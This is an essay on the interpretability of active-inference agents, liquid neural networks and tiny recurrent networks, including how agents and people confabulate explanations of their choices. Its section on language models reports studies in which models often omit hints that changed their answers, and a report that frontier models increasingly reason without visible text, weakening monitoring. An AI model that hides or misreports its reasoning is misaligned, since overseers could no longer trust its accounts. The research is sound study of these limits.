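In a small example from *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026), a pair of pixels takes the values (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) over time, and the hidden state takes the values 1, 2, 2 and 3. Each state is just the index of a pattern that has occurred. This helps readability, because anyone can look up the pattern.

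The tables stay small because each group has only one parent, and the model treats the groups under a parent as independent once the parent's state is known. For instance, a parent with 100 states and four groups with 50 states each needs four tables of 5,000 entries. A single table covering every combination of the parent and the four groups would need 625 million.

Friston and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They built the hierarchy from 13 examples of each digit and then trained it on 10,000 images. It has more than 6,000 states at the lowest level, about 1,000 at the second and about 500 at the third. The fourth level has ten states, which have names because the researchers supplied the digit labels. A person can draw what any of the other states stands for, from local strokes at the low levels to whole digits higher up, but most of these several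 thousand patterns have no names.

The model classified 95.1% of 1,000 test images correctly. Its accuracy was 99.8% on the half of the images it rated most probable, so these ratings can help identify likely errors. Convolutional networks have long exceeded 99% on the full MNIST test set. Friston and colleagues say they are not writing a machine learning paper and decline to benchmark their examples. Two years later, Zaghw and colleagues, who include Friston, still list comparison with task-specific baselines as future work.

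### A readable model of Pong

A second example further shows how hierarchy affects the meaning of learned variables. Friston and colleagues generated 21,280 frames of a simple version of Pong with random paddle movements. They kept 1,024 frames, from stretches of play that ran from one hit to the next without a miss. The program compressed these into 233 "events" of four time steps each in about 18 seconds on a personal computer. In the example they report, it never missed the ball.

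At this size the model is fairly easy to inspect. One diagram shows how many events separate each event from a hit, and the number is at most 16 for almost all of them. A person could use the diagram to predict where the agent was in trouble.

The top level, however, has no variable that means "move the paddle left." Friston and colleagues explain that the agent doesn't explicitly represent its actions. It predicts a series of screens that leads to a hit, and a lower-level process moves the paddle to make the prediction come true. Someone asking why the paddle moved left would have to infer the reason from the predicted screens.

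The top level also has just one variable, for the state of the whole screen. If the game had a second ball that moved independently, the model could need an event for each combination, up to 233² = 54,289. In practice it would have fewer, because it stores only the patterns it has seen, but then its record of the possible situations would be incomplete. AXIOM, which also uses explicit variables, avoids this by giving each object its own.

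Zaghw and colleagues rewrote the program in Python, checked the results against the original, and described several places where the program departs from the published equations. When a probability is itself uncertain, the equations average its logarithm, but the program averages the probability first and then takes the logarithm. If a probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the program uses 0.5, while the equations give 0.3. Someone could read the equations carefully, with nothing hidden from them, and still predict the wrong behaviour.

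### The argument over names

Computer scientists have long worried about misleading names. McDermott (1976) called them "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* explains the term as giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that the parts do what the names suggest.

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, applies a similar criticism to probability models. His example is a textbook network in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep and, through it, productivity. Replacing the variable names with random strings removes most of the network's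 apparent clarity. Wentworth sees interpretability as the work of connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and he says that checking whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees is no easier than checking what a neuron represents.

A later reviewer of the post accepts Wentworth's main point but objects to the title, suggesting that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". The reviewer argues that a probability model with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to do the same thing, but that people can't read either model if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion.

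Other critics defended the structure of these models. They argued that it would be real progress to discover that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on a large network of variables, even without knowing what the variables were. With an explicit probability model, researchers know this structure from the start. A researcher in probabilistic programming added that designers usually restrict such models to meaningful parts, such as pen strokes for handwriting or trends and cycles for a series of measurements, so that a learned model consists of things people recognise.

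The rotated ball supports Wentworth's point about meaning, but his claim that the two kinds of model are equally hard to check is much less convincing. AXIOM's designers could predict and fix its trouble with recoloured objects because the model was small and they had chosen its basic quantities. A larger model that learned everything from raw data would have neither advantage. *Active Inference* (2026) describes agents as breaking continuous input into discrete categories and reasoning with them, and adds that having a model is what matters, whether or not it is correct. Such an agent could work well with categories that no person uses.

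### A brain-like model with millions of entries

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of hypothetical AI that learns by the same principles as the human brain. He thinks the human cortex learns its model of the world from scratch, and that an AI built the same way would end up with a model containing millions of unlabelled entries. He supports interpretability research but warns against relying on it. Some entries may be hard to describe, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson persuasive. Even if a person could understand any single entry, a million entries at an hour each would take one person about 500 working years. Automated labelling could shorten that considerably, but someone would then have to check the labels.

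Byrnes thinks it is a distraction to ask whether such a model would be easier to read than a large language model, because these difficulties would remain either way. That goes a little too far, since a model ten times easier to read takes a tenth of the labour. But he also points out that a brain-like system would keep learning while in use, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again, and a less careful competitor might not pause. Much smaller systems already have a version of this problem. AXIOM's clusters change during play, so a name that fits a cluster early in a game may not fit it by the end.

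## Systems that report on their own reasoning

Albarracin and colleagues also want the agent to explain itself. They argue that engineers could build introspection into an AI system, because active inference researchers have modelled it in humans. The system would then describe its beliefs and reasons in ordinary language. This would help the patients and bank customers who can't read a generative model, provided the descriptions are accurate.

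### Beliefs about beliefs

*Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) proposes a system with three levels, where each level above the first takes the beliefs of the one below as data. The first level infers the state of the world and chooses outward actions. The second infers and directs the agent's attention, and the third tracks whether the agent is aware of where its attention is. The paper uses this model to simulate someone whose mind wanders during a task that requires concentration.

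In this literature, "transparent" confusingly describes a mental process that the agent sees through without noticing, like a clean window. Introspection makes the process "opaque", meaning the agent can perceive it and perhaps report it.

The umbrella agent can show how the levels work together, using invented numbers for attention. Its initial belief in rain is 0.3, and it glances at the wet ground. If it is paying attention, its belief rises to 0.66 and it takes the umbrella. If it is distracted, it gives the glance little weight and treats wet ground as almost equally likely in rain (0.6) and in dry weather (0.5). Its belief then rises only to 0.34, and it leaves the umbrella at home.

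The second level uses this weak response as evidence about whether the agent is paying attention. Suppose the agent is distracted one time in five, and its belief barely moves after 70% of the glances it makes while distracted and 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is distracted is 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64. It can redirect its attention, discard the first glance and look again, which brings its belief in rain to 0.66.

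The third level affects how much weight the second gives such evidence. If the agent is monitoring itself poorly, the two percentages might be 45 and 35 instead. The probability of distraction is then only 0.24, and the agent leaves without the umbrella, unaware that it was distracted. With good monitoring, it has the information needed to report that it was distracted and looked again.

*A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2025), which extends this model, reports that mind-wandering fell in the simulations when awareness of attention was higher. *Thoughtseeds as Latent Causes* (Kavi, Friedman and Patow, 2026) continues the work with a simulation of meditation that moves between focus on the breath, mind-wandering, noticing and redirecting attention. These models are attempts to explain human experience. They might help an agent control its attention, but they don't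 test whether its reports would help anyone understand its decisions.

### Simulated agents that answer questions

Albarracin and colleagues cite the model of emotional awareness in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying emotional awareness* (Smith, Lane and Parr, 2019) as evidence that an agent can report its own states. *Simulating Emotions* (Smith, Parr and Friston, 2019), a related paper, describes step by step how such a report can arise.

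The agent is sad, afraid, angry or happy, and has to work out which. It can check whether it feels pleasant or unpleasant, how aroused it is, whether it wants to approach or avoid, what social situation it is in, and whom it blames. It can make up to four of these checks before it reports. In one run, it found an unpleasant feeling, then blame directed at someone else, then an urge to approach. In the agent's model, the unpleasant feeling counts against happiness, the blame against sadness, and the urge to approach against fear, and it reported that it was angry.

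The agent chooses its report in the same way as any other action. It prefers to be told that its answer is correct, so it reports once further checking would tell it little. The report therefore reflects the agent's belief only as long as the feedback depends on the true emotion. If the designers always marked "happy" as correct, and the agent's model included this, the agent would say "happy" whatever it believed. It also names its state without giving reasons.

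Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, built an agent that gives reasons for its actions. It starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the third arm shows which. The agent has two moves, and once it enters the left or right arm it has to stay there. In the run they describe, it went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right, and collected it.

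They then asked the agent to explain its first move, and it answered that it had not known where the reward was, so it had explored by going to the cue. When they asked about the second move, it answered that it had known where the reward was and had gone to the right arm to get it. Both answers match the beliefs recorded during the maze task. The agent gave the two arms equal probability before the first move and was certain after seeing the cue.

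The answers come from an upper level of the model, which tracks the two moves, the reward's location and which move the question is about. Together, these determine the words that fill the gaps in a prepared sentence. If the question is about the first move and that move was to the cue, the words are "did not know", "explored" and "the cue".

The agent therefore infers its reason from what it did, through a connection the designers wrote, rather than looking up what it believed at the time. An agent that already knew where the reward was and visited the cue out of habit would presumably give the same answer. But the upper level also influences which moves the agent favours, so the explanation is not entirely after the fact.

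Parr and Pezzulo show what can go wrong by asking the agent to explain itself when it has never been through the maze. It has no option to say "I don't know". It first answered that it had not known where the reward was but had gone straight to it on the left. The program treats the agent's own words as evidence, and its second answer was more coherent, saying that it had guessed and got it wrong. The researchers could see that both answers were false because the agent's recorded beliefs showed that it was unsure where it had been.

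They conclude that "insight is confabulation", and that evidence constrains it to varying degrees. They also suggest letting the agent answer that it doesn't know.

### A language model between the beliefs and the user

If the agent answers in prepared sentences, a person can trace each word of the answer to a variable. Albarracin and colleagues suggest using a large language model to put the agent's beliefs into words, although they describe such models as black boxes. This would make the explanations more flexible, but the language model could write something the beliefs don't support.

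A language model could easily give the wrong explanation for the umbrella agent that hasn't seen the ground. The agent's belief in rain is 0.3, and it leaves the umbrella at home only because it gets credit for information. The language model might explain that rain was unlikely, which sounds sensible. A user who believed this would try to correct the agent by adjusting its forecast, when the problem was the credit for information.

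To catch this, a developer could save the agent's beliefs, preferences and scores at each decision and then run two tests:

1. Change one quantity and run the agent again. Without the credit for information, this agent takes the umbrella, so an accurate explanation of the original choice has to mention that credit.
2. Keep the action the same but give the language model the record of an agent that had a different reason for it, such as one whose belief in rain was 0.05. If the explanation doesn't change, the language model is making up a plausible reason for the action.

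The developer could also show people only the agent's explanations and ask them to predict what it would do in slightly different situations. These tests take little work for a small agent because the program can calculate the correct answers.

### How well people explain their own choices

The appeal to human introspection assumes that people are fairly good at it. The best-known evidence against this comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

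In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". Some of them may have been right, since about half of these answers would have come up anyway.

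Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The psychologist Norman Maier casually set one cord swinging as a hint, and people typically then solved the problem within 45 seconds by making a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, and all of them said it had helped and the real one had not.

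Choice blindness is perhaps even more striking, because the experimenters know what each person chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

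Participants noticed at once that the photographs had been swapped in only 13% of the 354 swapped trials, or at most 26% counting everything they said afterwards. Raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. The researchers secretly switched the samples, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half.

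These experiments don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, though they add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that participants had some access to their own mental processes. In the photograph study, some explanations of swapped choices clearly referred to the face the person originally picked. The choices in all these studies also mattered little to the people making them.

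The debate continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. This argument has some merit, since a shopper may know that the last pair seemed the softest without knowing why, and the effect of position is visible only when someone compares many shoppers.

But the cause that the shopper misses is often what an auditor of an AI system needs to know. If a lending system favoured whichever application came last, a sincere account of the applicant's merits would hide the fault. Copying human introspection could lead a machine to explain its choices fluently but wrongly, as people do. Parr and Pezzulo's agent already does this when it has no memory of the maze. Active inference has an advantage here because the agent's beliefs are recorded, and people have no comparable record.

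### What language models report about themselves

Researchers have run experiments similar to the word-pair experiment on large language models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

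In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether models can report their internal states. He added the activity pattern for a concept to a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the most effective strength and position. The model therefore has some access to its internal states, but its reports are too unreliable for an auditor to depend on.

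Newer models may do better on both tests. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less written reasoning to check.

The language model in the active inference proposal would describe numbers in its input that another program had calculated. This is easier than describing its own workings, so its poor record in describing those workings doesn't show that it would fail at this task. A developer could also compare every explanation with the recorded numbers.

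## Liquid networks and their few neurons

The driving controller has 19 control neurons, which its designers consider few enough for a person to follow each one while the car drives. It keeps no record of beliefs, and nobody named its neurons in advance. In MIT's *These neural networks know what they're doing*, Hasani makes a similar claim about later networks of the same family: "we can know and point out how they function and make decisions."

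### What one cell computes

A liquid network is recurrent, which means that its cells pass signals to one another over time and earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Each cell has a state x, a single number that changes according to this equation:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

- dx/dt is how fast the state is changing.
- τ is the cell's basic time constant. Without any input, x decays towards zero and loses about 63% of its value every τ seconds.
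- f(x, I) is how strongly the incoming signals act on the cell at that moment. It depends on the input I and on the states of the connected cells, through parameters that the network learns.
- A is the value towards which those signals pull x. A positive A excites the cell and a negative A inhibits it.

Since f appears twice, a strong signal both pulls the state towards A and makes the cell react faster. If f stays constant, x settles at fA / (1/τ + f), with an effective time constant of 1 / (1/τ + f). These networks are called "liquid" because this time constant changes with the input.

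Suppose τ is 1 second, A is 1, and the car is on a straight road where f is 0.25. The cell's state x settles at 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Then a bend comes into view and f jumps to 3. Now x changes at a rate of −(1 + 3) × 0.2 + 3 × 1 = 2.2 per second, so over a step of 0.1 seconds it rises by 0.22, to 0.42. If f stays at 3, x settles at 0.75. The effective time constant has fallen from 0.8 seconds to 0.25 seconds.

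This way of taking a step is simple but can go badly wrong. A step of a full second would put x at 2.4, far above the 0.75 it is heading for. In his doctoral thesis, Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, uses a safer formula, which for this cell and a step of length Δ is:

new x = (x/Δ + fA) / (1/Δ + 1/τ + f)

It gives 0.36 after 0.1 seconds (the exact answer is 0.38) and 0.64 after one second. The driving controller takes six such steps for every camera frame.

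Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, derive the equation from a standard model of a biological neuron as an electrical circuit. The term 1/τ represents charge leaking through the cell's membrane. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases molecules that open channels in the receiving cell. f represents how far those channels are open, and A is the voltage at which current through them stops. Modeling electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell, instead gives an older design, the continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), whose time constants are fixed.

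A cell with several synapses has a separate f and A for each, and their effects add up. Suppose a second synapse also has an f of 3 but pulls towards −1. The two pulls cancel and the cell settles at 0, as it would with no input, but its effective time constant is 0.14 seconds instead of 1. Someone who recorded only the state would confuse a cell under two strong opposing signals with an idle one, so Hasani records both the state and the time constant.

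Each parameter therefore has a clear physical interpretation, unlike those in most artificial networks, but knowing the parameters is not enough to tell whether a neuron's value of 0.75 represents a sharp bend, a nearby kerb or something with no name.

### Four layers with random connections

A neural circuit policy (NCP) arranges liquid cells in four layers. In the driving controller, 32 sensory neurons carry the features from the camera, 12 interneurons combine them, and 6 command neurons, which also connect to one another, pass signals to a single motor neuron. The motor neuron outputs the curvature of the path the car should follow, and a formula converts that curvature into a steering angle. The count of 19 neurons leaves out the sensory neurons.

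The connection to the worm is fairly loose. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, had taken a model of a real worm circuit and adjusted its parameters to perform control tasks. For the driving controller, Hasani kept the worm's layered plan but let a program choose the individual connections:

1. Connect each sensory neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen interneurons, and each interneuron to a fixed number of random command neurons.
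2. Find any cell that has no incoming connection and give it an average number of them, again at random.
3. Add random connections among the command neurons.
4. Connect a random selection of command neurons to the motor neuron.

The program also randomly sets each connection to be excitatory or inhibitory. One cell can therefore excite some targets and inhibit others, which breaks Dale's principle.

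The controller has 253 synapses, about a quarter of the 969 it would have if every sensory and control neuron connected to every control neuron. Having fewer connections makes signals easier to trace. Interneurons, for example, receive signals only from the sensory layer, so one that is active in left turns can't be copying the steering command. But a neuron's position shows only its layer. Any specific job it has comes from training, and someone has to discover it afterwards, so the driving controller is not explainable by design under the strict definition.

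### The network in front of the controller

The 32 features come from a convolutional network, which processes the camera image in five layers. Hasani's thesis lists 79,420 parameters for this part and 1,065 for the NCP. About 98.7% of the system's parameters are therefore outside the part with 19 neurons. (MIT CSAIL quotes Lechner's slightly lower total of 75,000.)

Hasani compared the NCP with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that uses gates to control what it remembers. The LSTM had 64 cells and 24,897 parameters, and it received its input from the same kind of camera network as the NCP. Replacing the LSTM with the NCP makes the controller 23 times smaller but the whole system only 23% smaller.

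The last convolutional layer produces eight filtered versions of the image, and the system computes four learned weighted sums from each. The control neurons receive only these 32 sums. The sums have no names, so an explanation such as "the car turned left because feature 5 rose" leaves out what feature 5 represents. The camera network can also mistake the edge of a shadow for the edge of the road, which would send the car the wrong way even if every control neuron worked correctly. Trees cast shadows across the road on the team's test track, so Hasani drew artificial shadows on the training images.

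The team used saliency maps to highlight the parts of an image that the camera network responds to. The method, VisualBackProp, averages the activity of all the filters in each layer. Starting with the deepest layer's average, it repeatedly enlarges the result and multiplies it by the average from the layer before, until the map is the size of the image. Hasani told AIhub that the networks focus on the kerbside and the horizon, which he called highly desirable. The maps are useful for catching a network that responds mainly to the sky or the trees.

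Averaging the filters removes information about which pattern each one detected, so a bright kerb on the map could mean that the network measured its angle, its distance or just its contrast with the road. The calculation also leaves out the 32 weighted sums and the 19 control neurons. A region can therefore appear bright even if it has no effect on the controller's output.

### How the designers read the cells

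Hasani and colleagues trained the controller on recordings of a person driving round a private track, and then let it steer a real car round the same track. They recorded the state and the effective time constant of every cell and drew them as coloured lines on a map of the route. From these maps, Hasani's thesis describes five cells:

- The motor neuron's activity follows the main manoeuvres, and its responses become smoother in turns.
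- Interneuron 1 is active in left turns, when it also reacts faster.
- Interneuron 2 is active in right turns.
- Command neuron 1 is active on straight stretches and switches off in left turns.
- Command neuron 2 handles small corrections on straight stretches.

He adds that every other cell can be read in the same way. His claim about the role of every cell in any driving decision seems to be based on this.

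The descriptions are plausible, and anyone can check them against the maps, but the maps show only when a cell is active, not what it contributes. In each test the car drove one lap anticlockwise, so every left turn came with its own trees, shadows and roadside. Interneuron 1 could be responding to the curve of the road or to something else visible at the left-hand bends. Even if it does detect left turns, the controller may not need it, because other cells may carry the same signal.

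The obvious test is to switch off interneuron 1 and see whether the car still takes left turns. Hasani's chapter on driving doesn't report this test, although another chapter of the same thesis uses the method on LSTM cells. A claim about a cell's role in *any* decision is stronger still, because it requires estimating how the steering would have differed at that moment without the cell. This should be easy to calculate because the controller is small.

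One of Hasani's own results suggests that the cells' roles are less distinct than the five descriptions imply. He used principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern of joint activity that accounts for the most variation in the cells. In the NCP, that pattern accounted for 92% of the variation, compared with 51% in the LSTM and 60% in the CT-RNN. The NCP's pattern took different values on bends and on straight roads.

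Hasani presents this as evidence that the controller has learned the basic manoeuvres concisely, which is fair. But it also means that the cells mostly rise and fall together, or in opposition, so a person can easily learn the one thing most of them track, and each cell's distinct contribution has to lie mainly in the remaining 8%. Cells with large swings also dominate the figure, and a cell with small swings could still do something important.

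### Decision trees for each cell

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues tried to replace visual judgement with measurements. They compared six kinds of small network on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged robot run, and steering a car from camera images. The networks were the NCP, the LSTM, a simpler gated network (GRU), an ordinary fully connected network, a network that combines recurrence with differential equations (ODE-RNN), and a closed-form continuous-time network (CfC). The CfC is also liquid, but it uses a direct formula instead of many small steps.

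After training a network, the researchers recorded each cell's activity along with the true state of the world. For driving, this state was the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading relative to the road. They then fitted a decision tree to each cell to predict its activity from that state. Each path through the tree is a rule that links a situation, such as "the car is right of centre and pointing left", to how the cell behaves.

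Their most informative score is the mutual information gap. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each rule, the researchers find the cell whose activity reveals most about whether the rule applies, subtract the figure for the second-best cell, and divide by the total uncertainty. Suppose a rule applies half the time, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best cell provides 0.6 bits and the next provides 0.5, the gap is 0.1. If the next provides only 0.2, the gap is 0.4, and an observer has a much better reason to watch that one cell. (The actual formula also corrects for overlap between rules.)

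A second score, modularity, is higher when each cell relates to one rule and not to others.

| Network | Gap, pendulum | Gap, running | Gap, driving | Modularity, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.970 |
| GRU | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.980 |
| LSTM | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.985 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.977 |
| CfC | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.968 |
| NCP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.977 |

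The NCP has the largest gap in all three tasks, and in driving its gap is twice the LSTM's. The CfC ranks near the bottom in driving. If liquid dynamics were responsible for the NCP's score, we would expect the CfC to do better, so the comparison suggests that the wiring matters more than the dynamics.

The NCP does less well on modularity, the score that bears on mixed selectivity. In driving, the LSTM and the GRU both score slightly higher. Wang and colleagues also describe a large gap as a sign that cells track single behaviours, but their formula compares cells with one another, so one cell could be the best guide to three different rules without lowering the gap for any of them.

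The comparison is also uneven because the researchers read only the command neurons in the NCP but the whole recurrent state in the other recurrent networks. If an interneuron carried nearly the same information as a command neuron, it would have been the second-best cell and reduced the gap, but the researchers left interneurons out. They also reported no measure of variation between training runs for the driving scores, whereas they repeated the other two tasks five times.

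Wang and colleagues then compared their scores with the size of the explanations. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found that people take longer over explanations with more or longer rules, and like them less. The NCP had the simplest trees in the pendulum and running tasks. In driving, the GRU had slightly fewer rules per cell (3.9 against 4.1), and its rules were slightly shorter. Nobody showed the trees from either network to people.

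The researchers acknowledge that the trees have limits. The trees describe cells only in terms of quantities that a person chose beforehand, so a cell that responded to shadows would get a tree about lane position. Each tree also describes only a single moment, although recurrent networks are designed to have memory.

The running task gives perhaps the best example of a useful reading. One command neuron in the NCP was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip forward. An engineer could monitor that cell and intervene before the robot fell, which comes close to meeting the working definition of interpretability.

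### Wiring or liquid dynamics

Wang and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations directly because they had no network with the NCP's wiring and ordinary cells. Farsang and colleagues had such a network. They trained liquid and CT-RNN controllers, with and without the four-layer wiring, to keep a simulated car in its lane. They then measured the average correlation between each cell's activity and the road's curvature, ignoring the sign, so 1 means a cell follows the bends perfectly (or in perfect opposition) and 0 means it has no such relation to them.

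They didn't report a fully connected CT-RNN with 19 cells, but a later paper includes one: Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, compared nine kinds of recurrent network, all with 19 fully connected neurons. Taking its results in the order in which the paper lists the networks elsewhere, the summer scores for 19 cells are:

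| | Four-layer wiring | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid cells | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| CT-RNN cells | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The comparison combines two papers with slightly different methods. Farsang and Grosu correlated the cells with the controller's steering output instead of the road. But both papers report almost the same summer score for a fully connected liquid network (0.66 and 0.67), so the difference in method probably had little effect.

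If so, either the wiring or the use of liquid cells is enough on its own. The wiring raises the correlation a great deal for ordinary cells but not for liquid ones. In winter scenes, the fully connected liquid network scored slightly higher than the sparse one, at 0.70 against 0.64. This is evidence against the wiring explaining the NCP's advantage, at least on this measure. Correlations also varied widely between individual cells, with standard deviations of around 0.3.

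The wiring did help with driving. Farsang and colleagues tested five networks in 125 simulated drives per season without added noise. Only one, a fully connected CT-RNN with 64 cells, left the road, in 2% of winter drives. The sparse CT-RNNs and both liquid networks never did, so the more readable networks didn't crash more often.

Farsang and Grosu focus mainly on another kind of cell, which adds a second liquid element. The cell still changes with the input in the usual way, but its whole rate of change is also multiplied by another learned function of the input. Biologically, this corresponds to a membrane whose capacity to store charge varies. The best version reached a correlation of 0.77 in winter, against 0.66 for the plain liquid network, but in summer it scored slightly lower, 0.65 against 0.67. Farsang and Grosu claim correlations more than 1.5 times better than those of the other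 models, but the plain liquid network's results contradict this.

Farsang and Grosu also tested how stable the saliency maps were by adding random noise to the camera images and comparing the maps with and without it. The new cells had the most stable maps. This is a good sign for robustness but weak evidence of interpretability, because a network that always focused on the same patch of sky would also have a perfectly stable map.

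### What correlation with steering measures

Watching a cell that closely follows the steering reveals only that the car is turning, which the steering wheel already shows. The cell looks easy to interpret because its line on the map changes colour at every bend, but the reason for the turn would more likely be found in a cell that represented the distance to the kerb, or a shadow that the camera network had mistaken for a kerb. That cell might be silent for most of the drive, so it would have a low correlation with the steering and reduce the network's average.

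If all 19 cells in a controller carried identical copies of the output, Farsang and Grosu's correlation measure would give it a perfect score of 1. Its mutual information gap would be 0, because the second-best cell would be as good as the best. The correlation measures whether the cells have a visible relation to the car's behaviour, while the gap measures whether an observer can rely on one cell in particular. The two measures can therefore rank the same network first and last, which may explain part of the disagreement about wiring.

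Correlation is of some use, because an analyst has nowhere to start with a network whose cells show no recognisable pattern. The dense CT-RNN seems to be closer to that condition than the others. But correlation is a weak test, and a controller could pass it while steering off the road, since Farsang and Grosu compare the cells with the controller's own output.

None of these studies asked people to predict what a controller would do, or to find and repair a fault in one. By contrast, the AXIOM team repaired a failure they had predicted from their model. The researchers also have a stake in the results. Hasani and Daniela Rus, who helped develop the NCP, are among Wang's co-authors, and Grosu, another of its designers, co-wrote both papers with Farsang. They have published results that don't favour their design, such as the LSTM's modularity score, but a test by an independent group would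 be stronger evidence.

### From steering to language

Hasani, Lechner, Rus and Alexander Amini, who also worked on the driving controller, founded Liquid AI in 2023. The company builds language models that share very little with the controller. The LFM2 models it released in 2025 have between about 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters. Most of their layers are short convolutions, which combine each piece of text with the few pieces just before it. The others use attention, the usual way language models draw on earlier text.

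These layers don't solve the liquid equation, and they don't have the worm's arrangement of sensory, inter, command and motor neurons. They keep only the general idea that the input should control how strongly signals pass through the network, as f does in a liquid cell. The convolutions do this with gates, which multiply a signal by a number calculated from the input. But LSTMs have used gates since 1997, so gates are not distinctive of liquid networks.

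Liquid AI promotes the models mainly for their speed and low memory use on devices such as phones and laptops. Hasani's way of interpreting the driving controller wouldn't work on them, because it depended on comparing only 19 cells with one obvious quantity, the bend of the road. A language model has many thousands of units and no single quantity to compare them with.

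## Whether a small network is an understandable one

Networks without liquid cells or a worm's wiring can be as small as the driving controller. Researchers have studied small networks with no biological features closely enough to show what size alone contributes to interpretability.

### Networks with one to four units

The best case that small networks are understandable comes from psychology. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks to predict an individual animal's or person's next choice from previous choices and rewards. The networks used gated recurrent units, a standard engineering design.

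They used eight datasets from six tasks. In the simplest, reversal learning, a monkey chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the odds swap without warning partway through a block of trials. In the two-stage task, each choice usually leads to one of two states but sometimes to the other, and the states give rewards at different rates. A harder version, for mice, also reverses the links between choices and states. The human tasks had more options or more stages.

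For the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 standard models of learning. A network with a given number of units predicted choices better than every standard model that tracked the same number of changing quantities. Predictions stopped improving beyond two units for the monkeys and rats, and beyond four for the mice in the harder task. These networks store few quantities, but they have more parameters than the standard models. Networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 parameters, while the standard models have 2 to 10.

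A person can draw everything that a one-unit network does. Its memory of all past trials is a single number, which determines how strongly it prefers option A₁ to option A₂:

L = ln(P(A₁) / P(A₂))

At L = 0 the network chooses A₁ and A₂ equally often, and at L = 2 it chooses A₁ 88% of the time. Each trial has four possible outcomes, since the animal picks A₁ or A₂ and is either rewarded or not. For each outcome, the researchers plotted the change in L against its current value. The four curves form a phase portrait, and L settles where a curve reaches zero change.

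Suppose a monkey starts with a preference for A₁ (L = 2), keeps choosing it and gets nothing. In a simple reinforcement learning model, the value of A₁ fades, so L falls to 0 and stays there. A Bayesian model assumes that one option is always the good one, so it treats each failure of A₁ as a success for A₂, and L passes 0 until it shows a strong preference for A₂. In the network fitted to one monkey, the curves for unrewarded trials led to 0, so the monkey learned more like the first model. The curves also bent in ways that none of the standard models had predicted, for example because the monkey's rate of learning depended on how strong its preference already was.

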